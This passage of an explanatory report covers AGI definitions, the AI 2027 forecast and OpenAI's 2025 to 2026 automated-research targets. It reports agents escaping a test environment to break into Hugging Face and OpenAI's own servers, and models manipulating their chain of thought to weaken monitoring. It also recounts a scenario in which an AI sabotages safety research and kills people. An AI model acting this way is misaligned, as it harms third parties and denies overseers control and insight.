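- **Scaling.** Developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data. Even if no single model became superhuman, millions of fast copies of an AGI might be superhuman as a group.
- **New methods.** Researchers replace today's way of building AI, for example with a new architecture or training process. This pathway is the hardest to forecast.
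- **Collectives.** Many AGIs divide up work as people do in a company or a market, and together solve problems that none could solve alone.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI helps to produce better AI, by improving its designs, generating better training data or specialising within a group.

For the scaling pathway, Genewein and colleagues combine three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment grows by a factor of about 2.5, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. If the trends lasted a decade, effective computing power would grow ten-billion-fold. They stress that each figure is uncertain, and it is also unclear how much the extra computing power would improve ability.

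Several frictions could slow progress. Developers may run out of high-quality human text this decade, although data from simulations or from the models themselves might replace it. The demand for money, chips and energy may grow too fast to sustain. Recursive improvement faces an "evaluation problem", because a system that modifies itself needs reliable feedback on whether each change helps. The system would also have to wait for large experiments to finish and for factories to make new chips. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether these frictions would slow progress or halt it for years.

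Their work describes pathways to superintelligence without putting them in order or giving dates for when any of them will lead there. Forecasters can still use it to identify things to track, such as how much AI research is done by AI systems.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released Astra, Altman expected that its ability to generate new knowledge could bring the company closer to AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*. At the launch on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman ended his briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". News reports differed on whether he was speaking for the company. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that OpenAI itself thought Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, and quoted the Charter's definition. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that OpenAI was not officially calling it AGI and that Brockman had given a personal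 opinion.

Brockman pointed to Astra's skill with computers and its high score on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that test, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was not claiming the model was AGI. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes two other sceptics. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that no definition of AGI was stable enough to support the claim. The Charter's definition, for example, depends on what a society chooses to pay for. Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

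Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that current models are "not yet general enough" to be AGI, though they do not mention Astra by name. Their paper cites AI mathematics results from 2026, so they were not judging only models from a few years ago. They also see broad agreement that today's methods need additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training.

Different definitions do not fully explain this disagreement. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's Charter definition to their Exceptional level, two levels above Competent. If Brockman meant the Charter's definition, he thought Astra had met a higher standard than the one Genewein and colleagues thought current models had failed to meet. Neither company seems to have published a full placement of Astra on DeepMind's levels, which could settle the matter.

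Brockman's announcement did not oblige OpenAI to do anything for safety. The promise in the Charter applied only if a rival was about to reach AGI before OpenAI. Days after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

### Uneven abilities

Morris and colleagues compare their levels to the standard levels of driving automation, which help regulators and carmakers discuss self-driving cars. A graded scale could have made the argument about Astra more productive. "Astra is Competent at most cognitive tasks" is a testable claim that one childish mistake would not refute. Governments could also prepare for the risks of a level before any system reached it. For example, Morris and colleagues expect mass job losses to become a concern at the Expert level, and many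 of the most extreme risks at the top two levels.

The main objection is that AI's abilities are too uneven for a single level to describe. On a test of 100 tasks, a model might be Exceptional at 60, Competent at 25 and only Emerging at 15. It would be Exceptional AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, Competent if it means 80%, and Emerging if it means 90%. Laboratories could therefore agree on every result and still announce different levels. Fixing the tasks and the pass mark in advance would solve this, but any choice would favour some companies' models over others.

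The ten-part profile avoids the problem by keeping the scores separate, but anyone using it as a milestone still has to reduce those scores to a yes or no. Requiring a system to beat the human median in all ten faculties is a reasonable test of whether it is as general as a person. Direct tests of dangerous abilities are still better for triggering safety measures.

OpenAI had a threshold of that kind for Astra, which it could act on without deciding whether the model was AGI. Under its preparedness framework, a model reaches the "critical" level for cybersecurity if it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing after determining that the model could reach this level, and then gave only a small group of trusted testers access to its strongest cyber capabilities.

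## AI 2027: a dated forecast read as strategy

The levels published by OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank abilities without giving dates. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described period by period how AI might take over AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. They presented the scenario as a forecast and "not a recommendation or exhortation". But it is easy to read as advice because it describes a race between the United States and China whose ending depends on whether the leading American company slows down.

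Daniel Kokotajlo published a shorter scenario in 2021, in which he correctly predicted broad controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 and founded a non-profit, the AI Futures Project, to write the sequel, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts.

### Writing the scenario

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The group wrote the forecast one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped it and started again. They extrapolated trends, such as the growth of computing power, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

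They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8 to 14 people spend four hours playing out the development of AGI. The game starts in April 2027, just after an American company has built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, this is the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because major governments would then start to consider extreme moves. Most games end with superintelligence, and a few have ended in a world war. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staffers and journalists.

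In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained why the group didn't just choose the most likely event at every step. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely story for any one month leaves it out. But over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 63%. The group therefore tried to get the broad course of events right and accepted that many details would be wrong. Lifland gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story.

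### From coding agents to superintelligence

The leading company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain. Its main milestones are:

- **Mid-2025:** AI agents can order food or update a spreadsheet, but they are unreliable.
- **Early 2026:** AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast as people could manage alone.
- **Mid-2026:** China brings its AI companies' work together and makes acquiring computing power a priority.
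- **Early 2027:** AI comes close to automating all coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model.
- **March 2027:** OpenBrain has a superhuman coder.
- **September 2027:** It has a superhuman AI researcher.
- **End of 2027:** It has superintelligence.

Each AI helps build the next, so the last three steps take less than a year. The theft leaves China only a few months behind. When OpenBrain's staff find signs that their AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to slow down.

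In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs successors that share its goals, and companies and governments put it in charge of more and more because they fear falling behind. The two countries' AIs negotiate a peace deal that secretly serves the AIs, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI. This works, although a lead of a few months is too short to be sure of it, and a few people may end up with most of the power.

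Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first and then added a more hopeful one from roughly the same starting point. Lifland told AXRP that they also tried to write an ending that would hold up even if alignment took much longer than two or three months to solve, but struggled to find one with realistic geopolitics. That difficulty was useful because it showed that international agreement was the missing part of the plan.

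### The model behind the dates

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder. They defined this as AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

Their first method extrapolates the "time horizon" that the evaluator METR measures. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025, meaning it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the horizon was doubling about every 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's figures of seven months for 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months since 2024.

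They disagreed about how long the horizon has to be. Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was 10 years, because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. His 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, a 45% chance that the pace would stay constant and a 10% chance that it would slow down. He reasoned that someone who can manage a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year one, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many.

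A simplified calculation shows how much these choices matter. At 2,000 hours per work year, Lifland's 10 years is 20,000 hours. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months each, they take about 73 months, from the start of March 2025 to April 2031. Jurkovic's 1.5 months is 240 hours, which takes only 9.9 doublings.

| First doubling | Later doublings | 240 hours needed | 20,000 hours needed |
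|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | Same length | November 2028 | April 2031 |
| 4.5 months | Each 10% shorter | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| 7 months | Same length | December 2030 | September 2034 |
| 7 months | Each 10% shorter | December 2028 | December 2029 |

The dates differ by seven years, although every input comes from METR's data or the forecasters' own estimates. The full model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research, which makes the dates earlier.

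The second method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to master in about 2026. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between those tasks and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without automatic feedback. At the 2024 rate of progress, Lifland's central estimates total about 42 months, and those of forecasters from the company FutureSearch total about 75. They disagreed most about working without feedback, for which Lifland allowed six months and FutureSearch 18.

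Lifland trusted this second method more. It made 2027 the most likely year for a superhuman coder, but gave a median of December 2028. The median is later because the coder could arrive only a year or two before 2027 but decades after it. Jurkovic's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2030 after they considered factors outside the models. FutureSearch's was 2033, as Schwarz explains in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the writing began, but 2028 by publication.

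### titotal's critique

The most detailed technical criticism came in June 2025 from the pseudonymous blogger titotal. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal acknowledged that Lifland had already improved the model in some respects but held that most of the objections still stood. According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, much of the critique concerns the lack of justification for the shrinking doublings.

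If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months. AI would then reach any time horizon, even Lifland's 1,200 years, before the end of 2028. The starting point hardly matters either. If AI in March 2025 could only manage one-second tasks, it would reach Lifland's 20,000 hours just five months later than forecast, compared with almost four years later if the doubling time were constant. The forecast date therefore depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and there was little data to support that assumption.

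Lifland replied that anyone who assumes a much lower starting point should also lower the chance that growth is already accelerating. In his May 2025 revision, that chance rises as the time horizon gets longer. He still expects acceleration eventually, because an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed to fix several mistakes and offered titotal a $500 bounty. They did not think the errors overturned their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* partly takes their side, arguing that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

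The criticism of the curve is sound, but it weakens the scenario less than it might seem to. Kokotajlo and colleagues had mostly finished the story before METR published its data, and Lifland told AXRP that the timeline model served mainly to explain their reasoning. If the date came from judgement, faults in the model don't refute it, but the model's agreement with the story was also never strong independent evidence for the story.

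The revisions made the model's forecasts later. The May 2025 changes, which a reader named Peter Johnson suggested or inspired, made Lifland's median 18 months later in the first method and 15 months later in the second. The largest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns to research.

In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a bug in how the second method calculated how much AI would speed up progress along the way. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast. The bug had made the median about nine months too early. The AI Futures Project replaced the whole model that month. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it predicted a smaller speedup from AI before that point.

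### How the predictions have fared

Kokotajlo and Lifland have graded their own scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised this to between 70 and 90%.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
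| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Its yearly revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | About $20 billion |
| It is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | Zero to two months |
| AI mostly automates coding work in early 2026 | Close to what happened |
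| China unites its AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August |
| China's best models are about six months behind | About right |
| The leader is secure against major criminal hackers and insiders | Not yet |

The overall percentage depends on how the predictions are combined. In February, averaging by category gave between 58 and 66%, while averaging the individual predictions gave 75%. The second method gives a lot of weight to computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the first method, which was less favorable to their forecast.

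An error in a graph the group had shared made progress on the time-horizon prediction look slower than forecast. METR's measurements were at only 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027.

The fan wiki entry *AI 2027* quotes an outside check that found the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September. The entry cautions that the early predictions mostly extended existing trends, whereas the later ones depend on a much more controversial theory of AI improving itself. The accuracy of the 2025 predictions is therefore only modest evidence that those for 2027 will come true.

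### Forecasts for 2027 again

The group pushed its forecasts later during 2025 and brought them forward in 2026. The forecasts now focused on when an "automated coder" would arrive, defined as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 at the start of 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027. Lifland's median went from 2032 to January 2030, and Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecast in August, forecast January 2029.

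By then they preferred to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo put it at 2, meaning that AI added one programmer's worth of work for every programmer. He estimated that this added work would double every five months and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The added work would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. With the 3.5-month doubling time implied by surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date would be November 2027. The required uplift is easier to pin down than the required time horizon, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

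The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), is much more alarming. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI caused most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

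They also call for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown, because they don't think companies are on track to align such a researcher.

Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the probability of this much acceleration by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on an explanation. Their new forecasts draw on several simpler extrapolations, most of which point to the second half of 2027. But the biggest single influence was the METR report, which covers one company and gives a wide range.

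Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, agrees that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that faster AI research isn't evidence about other fields. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from hospitals, factories or courtrooms before it could outdo experts there, and collecting that data could take years. He also suspects that extra computing power for experiments explains some of the acceleration. His first objection is more important because it casts doubt on what would follow a superhuman AI researcher, even if one arrives in 2027 as forecast.

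### Reception and the race

AI 2027 attracted far more attention than its writers expected. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recommended it. Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Lifland thinks the scenario rightly led many people to take short timelines more seriously, and that those who entered AI safety because of it have a clearer picture of the threat. He was disappointed that it inspired few good alternative scenarios, despite the offer of $2,500 prizes.

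A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that the scenario's title named a year earlier than the forecasters' medians, so their warning could look false just before people needed it. Lifland replied that 2027 was roughly the most likely year, and the group added a note about this to the scenario in November 2025. The title has held up better than the critic expected, but the objection was fair because people remember a year more easily than a probability distribution.

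A more serious criticism is that a vivid story about a race encourages people to race. In the game models, talk of a race can be self-fulfilling when both racing and restraint are stable, and AI 2027 shows American readers a rival that steals their best model and stays a few months behind. Even in the hopeful ending, OpenBrain can slow down only because it has a lead, so a reader could easily conclude that the safest policy is to build a bigger lead.

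Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that a concrete story reveals questions that are easy to miss in a vague one and lets people say exactly where they disagree. The theft in the scenario, for example, supports the case for better security, which would protect a lead without speeding up anyone's research. The tabletop exercises also let people practise decisions they might otherwise first face in a crisis.

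Vance's interview with Douthat shows that a reader can know the scenario and still see the problem as a race. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His answer is weak evidence that the scenario encouraged racing, since he had argued for American dominance in AI before it came out. It isn't evidence that the scenario encouraged preparation either, and no government seems to have announced a policy because of AI 2027.

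The prediction that China would unite its AI projects in 2026 is one of the clearest misses in AI 2027 and the one most likely to provoke a race. An American official who planned around it would have been competing with a national project that, as far as the forecasters could tell in August, did not exist. Acting on a wrong forecast is more dangerous when the preparation would alarm a rival.

The risk would probably have been smaller if the scenario had included a convincing way for both countries to stop. The group tried to supply one in 2026 with AI 2040, a scenario that openly recommends what governments should do.

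## OpenAI's dated targets for automated research, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI has set itself public deadlines for automating its research. In 2023 it gave a new team four years to solve the alignment of superintelligence with the help of an automated researcher, but it disbanded the team within a year. In October 2025 it set deadlines of September 2026 for an AI research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. It says it met the first deadline.

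### Superalignment

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an AI alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to align systems much smarter than people. The company wanted an automated researcher because developers mostly train AI to behave well by having people judge its output, which stops working once people can't tell good output from bad. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

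The team wanted to use AI to help evaluate other AI, and to search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems inside a model. To test these methods, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the methods detected them. OpenAI said that solving the problem included convincing the machine-learning and safety communities that it was solved. This gave outsiders a say in judging success, but they had none when OpenAI later assessed its automated research intern.

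OpenAI also promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to this. The team got a much smaller share of the regular budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter, and OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for more. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

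The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's supply then grew tenfold, the promised amount would make up 2% of the total instead of 20%.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded their team of about 25 and reassigned the remaining members. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman as chief executive, although one said it had existed from the start. Altman and Brockman responded by emphasising rigorous testing of each new model.

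The deadline for solving alignment would have fallen in July 2027, eight months before the automated AI researcher is now due. OpenAI does not seem to have set a new one.

### An intern and a researcher

OpenAI (2025) announced its next targets in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, said the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" by September 2026. These would use a lot of computing power to speed up its researchers' work. The company wanted a "fully automated AI researcher" that could deliver larger research projects on its own by March 2028. Altman wrote the same day that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

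Both men warned that the dates could be wrong, and Altman added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." He said OpenAI was sharing its plans because they were in the public interest.

Asked by a viewer when AGI would arrive, Pachocki said people would probably look back on these years as the transition. OpenAI had once imagined AGI arriving at a single moment. It now saw a series of milestones, such as winning at chess, holding a conversation and solving maths problems, which showed roughly how many years away AGI was. Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it more useful to aim for an automated researcher and "define what that means" than to seek a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

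Automated research was a good choice of target because it is easier to test whether an AI can complete a research project than whether it meets the Charter's definition of AGI. Automated research also matters more for planning, because it could bring every later milestone closer.

But Altman and Pachocki did not give a test for either target that day, and people came up with their own interpretations. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* interpreted the intern as a version of ChatGPT that could read a paper and point out what was new. Its headline included the phrase "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028", although Altman was trying to avoid the term "AGI".

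About six months before the intern was due, Pachocki gave more detail in a podcast interview published by The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that an intern differs from a full researcher in how long it can work alone and how specific its instructions have to be. He did not expect a system that year to handle an instruction like "Go solve alignment", but thought it might try out a particular idea for improving a model or run an evaluation in a different way. The distinction is useful, but he gave no number of hours or success rate for deciding whether a system had met the target.

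### How the 2028 goal changed

OpenAI has described the 2028 goal in three ways.

| Date | What OpenAI aims for or expects by March 2028 | The role of people |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | A "fully automated AI researcher" that can deliver larger projects | None stated, since the system works "autonomously" |
| June 2026 | AI systems may do "a significant fraction of our research" | They work "in tandem" with the AI |
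| September 2026 | "An automated AI researcher" | They supervise it |

The June version, from Altman and Pachocki's company-wide plan *Built for broad benefit* (2026), is the weakest of the three. They called it an "internal belief" about what "may" happen, and a significant fraction could mean a quarter of the research or nearly all of it. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. If hours were the measure, AI would have been doing about three-quarters of the research and OpenAI would have met the June version more than 18 months early, though OpenAI does not claim this.

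In September, OpenAI repeated its goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, but it did not bring back the word "fully". OpenAI may have become more cautious about autonomy. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous. OpenAI may also have made the target easier. A system that needs supervision to finish a project might meet the current goal, but it would not have met the October 2025 one. The target is no easier if OpenAI only plans to supervise a system that could work alone.

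Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. OpenAI has not promised that in any of the three versions of its target. OpenAI could prevent an argument in 2028 about whether it met the target by publishing the test for it now.

### The September 2026 disclosure

On 6 September 2026, three days after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

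The implied pace is plausible. In October 2025, Pachocki said models could handle tasks that take people about five hours. Going from five hours to three eight-hour days (24 hours) by September took about 2.3 doublings in a little over ten months, or one every four and a half months. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed the same rate for AI 2027. The comparison is rough because Pachocki based his five hours partly on programming contests, which are much tidier than research.

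Most of OpenAI's evidence is about how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, whereas before June the ratio had been below one. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, explains that this ratio measures running time. For each eight-hour day that a person works, agents run for a total of 24.8 hours, often several at once, and the total includes agents started by other agents. The ratio does not show that research is 3.1 times as productive, because an agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as much to the total as one that succeeds.

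OpenAI also measured spending on inference, which means running models that have already been trained. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Over 250 working days, those rates would come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. At the start of the year, the median researcher had made only modest use of coding agents.

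OpenAI categorised the agents' work using a list of research activities from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building and running experiments, to analysing and communicating the results. Agent use grew in every category between January and August. Writing code was the largest category in January, and help with technical problems and monitoring of experiments then grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a tiny part of the total. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours for it.

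The most relevant evidence is how often the agents succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need for them and had an AI system judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several groups, but agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on harder tasks. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

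That last figure covers tasks of up to one working day, while OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks that take a few days. The same figure for three-day tasks would test the claim better. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which is reasonable but may make the agents look better than they are, because AI tends to improve fastest at work that is easy to check.

### What the figures cannot show

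OpenAI is fairly open about the limits of its measurements, which it calls preliminary. They miss some agent use and count managers and people who build infrastructure as researchers. The number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so the whole increase can't be credited to agents.

OpenAI also expects research as a whole to speed up by less than these figures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottleneck. If coding takes up half of a researcher's time and agents make it ten times as fast, the researcher finishes the whole job only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating" its research but does not say by how much. METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up is less certain than a count of agent hours, but it is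 much closer to what governments need to know.

### Who grades the goal?

The technology site Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had itself set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. It also pointed out that the definition leaves a lot to people, since the tasks must be well defined and a human directs the work.

The objection is stronger because OpenAI published its written definition together with the result. But the definition matches what Pachocki had said in March, so OpenAI did not simply invent it to fit the result. It is narrower than many people would have expected from the word "researcher", though arguably not from the word "intern".

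OpenAI argues that somebody has to go first, and it published its methods to encourage other companies to disclose their own figures and to help the field develop shared standards. It also thinks the law should require AI companies to report progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Some of what it published, such as the intervention rate, is unflattering, which makes the rest more believable.

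The disclosure is a good start on a standard, but some of the measures would be poor for comparing companies. A company with slow agents would report more agent-workdays than one whose agents did the same work faster, and a company that charged higher prices would report more spending. Success and intervention rates would be better if every company used the same tasks and an outside evaluator checked a sample of the results. The same objection applies to Anthropic, which also grades its own safety goals.

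### What happened when OpenAI restricted one model

The disclosure also contains rare evidence about what happens when a company slows down. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information for a task. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The computing power used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted.

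On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and moved work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the workloads that OpenAI analysed. For every 100 chips originally in use, the number used by Astra-class models fell from about 25 to 10 and the number used by other models rose from 75 to 88, so total use fell by only about 2%.

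This matters for any agreement to slow down. If two companies promised to stop training their most advanced models, inspectors could truthfully report that both had stopped, while nearly all of the chips were still being used for smaller models or for experiments that would make the next large model cheaper to train. The agreement could still be worthwhile if the danger came mainly from the most advanced models. To slow research as a whole, it would also have to limit total computing power or restrict the freed chips to uses such as safety research or serving customers. OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should cover how to use restricted compute.

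The evidence covers one week at one company. OpenAI was trying to secure a model at the time, so its researchers had good reason to keep the chips in use. The July shutdown had a very different effect because it restricted a service many teams relied on and left them with fewer places to move their work.

### Calls for a slowdown

In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects and make it possible to slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. They thought this necessary because the incentives of commercial and national competition are hard to escape. They did not say what should trigger a slowdown or who could order one.

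Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on the same day as the September disclosure. He wrote that he expected and hoped for "voluntary slowdowns to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". He wanted the safety policies that companies write for themselves to become widely mandated standards, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce them.

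His main reason was that OpenAI is losing its best way of monitoring its models, which is reading their reasoning. Many models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish it during training, so that models have no incentive to hide bad intentions. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without reasoning in words.

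In October 2025, Pachocki had described this kind of monitoring as promising but fragile. Less than a year later, OpenAI's automated research intern was on schedule, but the company was less able to monitor the intern's reasoning. It had not set a date for improving that monitoring.

Kahn finds it somewhat circular that Pachocki wants a slowdown but also argues that the world needs more powerful AI to defend itself against powerful AI. Pachocki's other reasons for continuing are that he thinks OpenAI can stay at the frontier only by pursuing RSI, and that people will need AI's help to solve alignment. But he also says that greatly accelerating AI research may not be the right choice for the research community as a whole.

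This is a coherent position for a company in a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can sincerely prefer that everyone stop and still keep going because it expects its rivals to continue. But a public target for March 2028 gives those rivals reason to expect OpenAI to keep going too. OpenAI says it will slow down or stop if it cannot make its systems safe enough. The target would be more reassuring if OpenAI named a test of monitoring or alignment that it had to pass first, but none of the target's three versions includes one.

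The US government has shown little interest in helping with a slowdown. Two days after Pachocki's essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause", arguing that China wouldn't, Axios reported. Some members of Congress are more worried. In an August letter about the Hugging Face incident, Rep. Casar's office asked whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before putting guardrails in place.

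### The October dismissals

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers gave different accounts of why.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three employees it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations.

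The researchers believe that OpenAI put its corporate interests ahead of safety. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors.

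There isn't enough public evidence to show which account is right. A company can have good reasons to control what its staff share, even with an evaluator it has invited. But METR depends on companies for access to their models, and an evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to talk to it. If OpenAI wants outsiders to believe its assessment of whether it met the 2028 target, it could publish clear rules on what its researchers may tell evaluators.

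## Anthropic's safety roadmap, 2026

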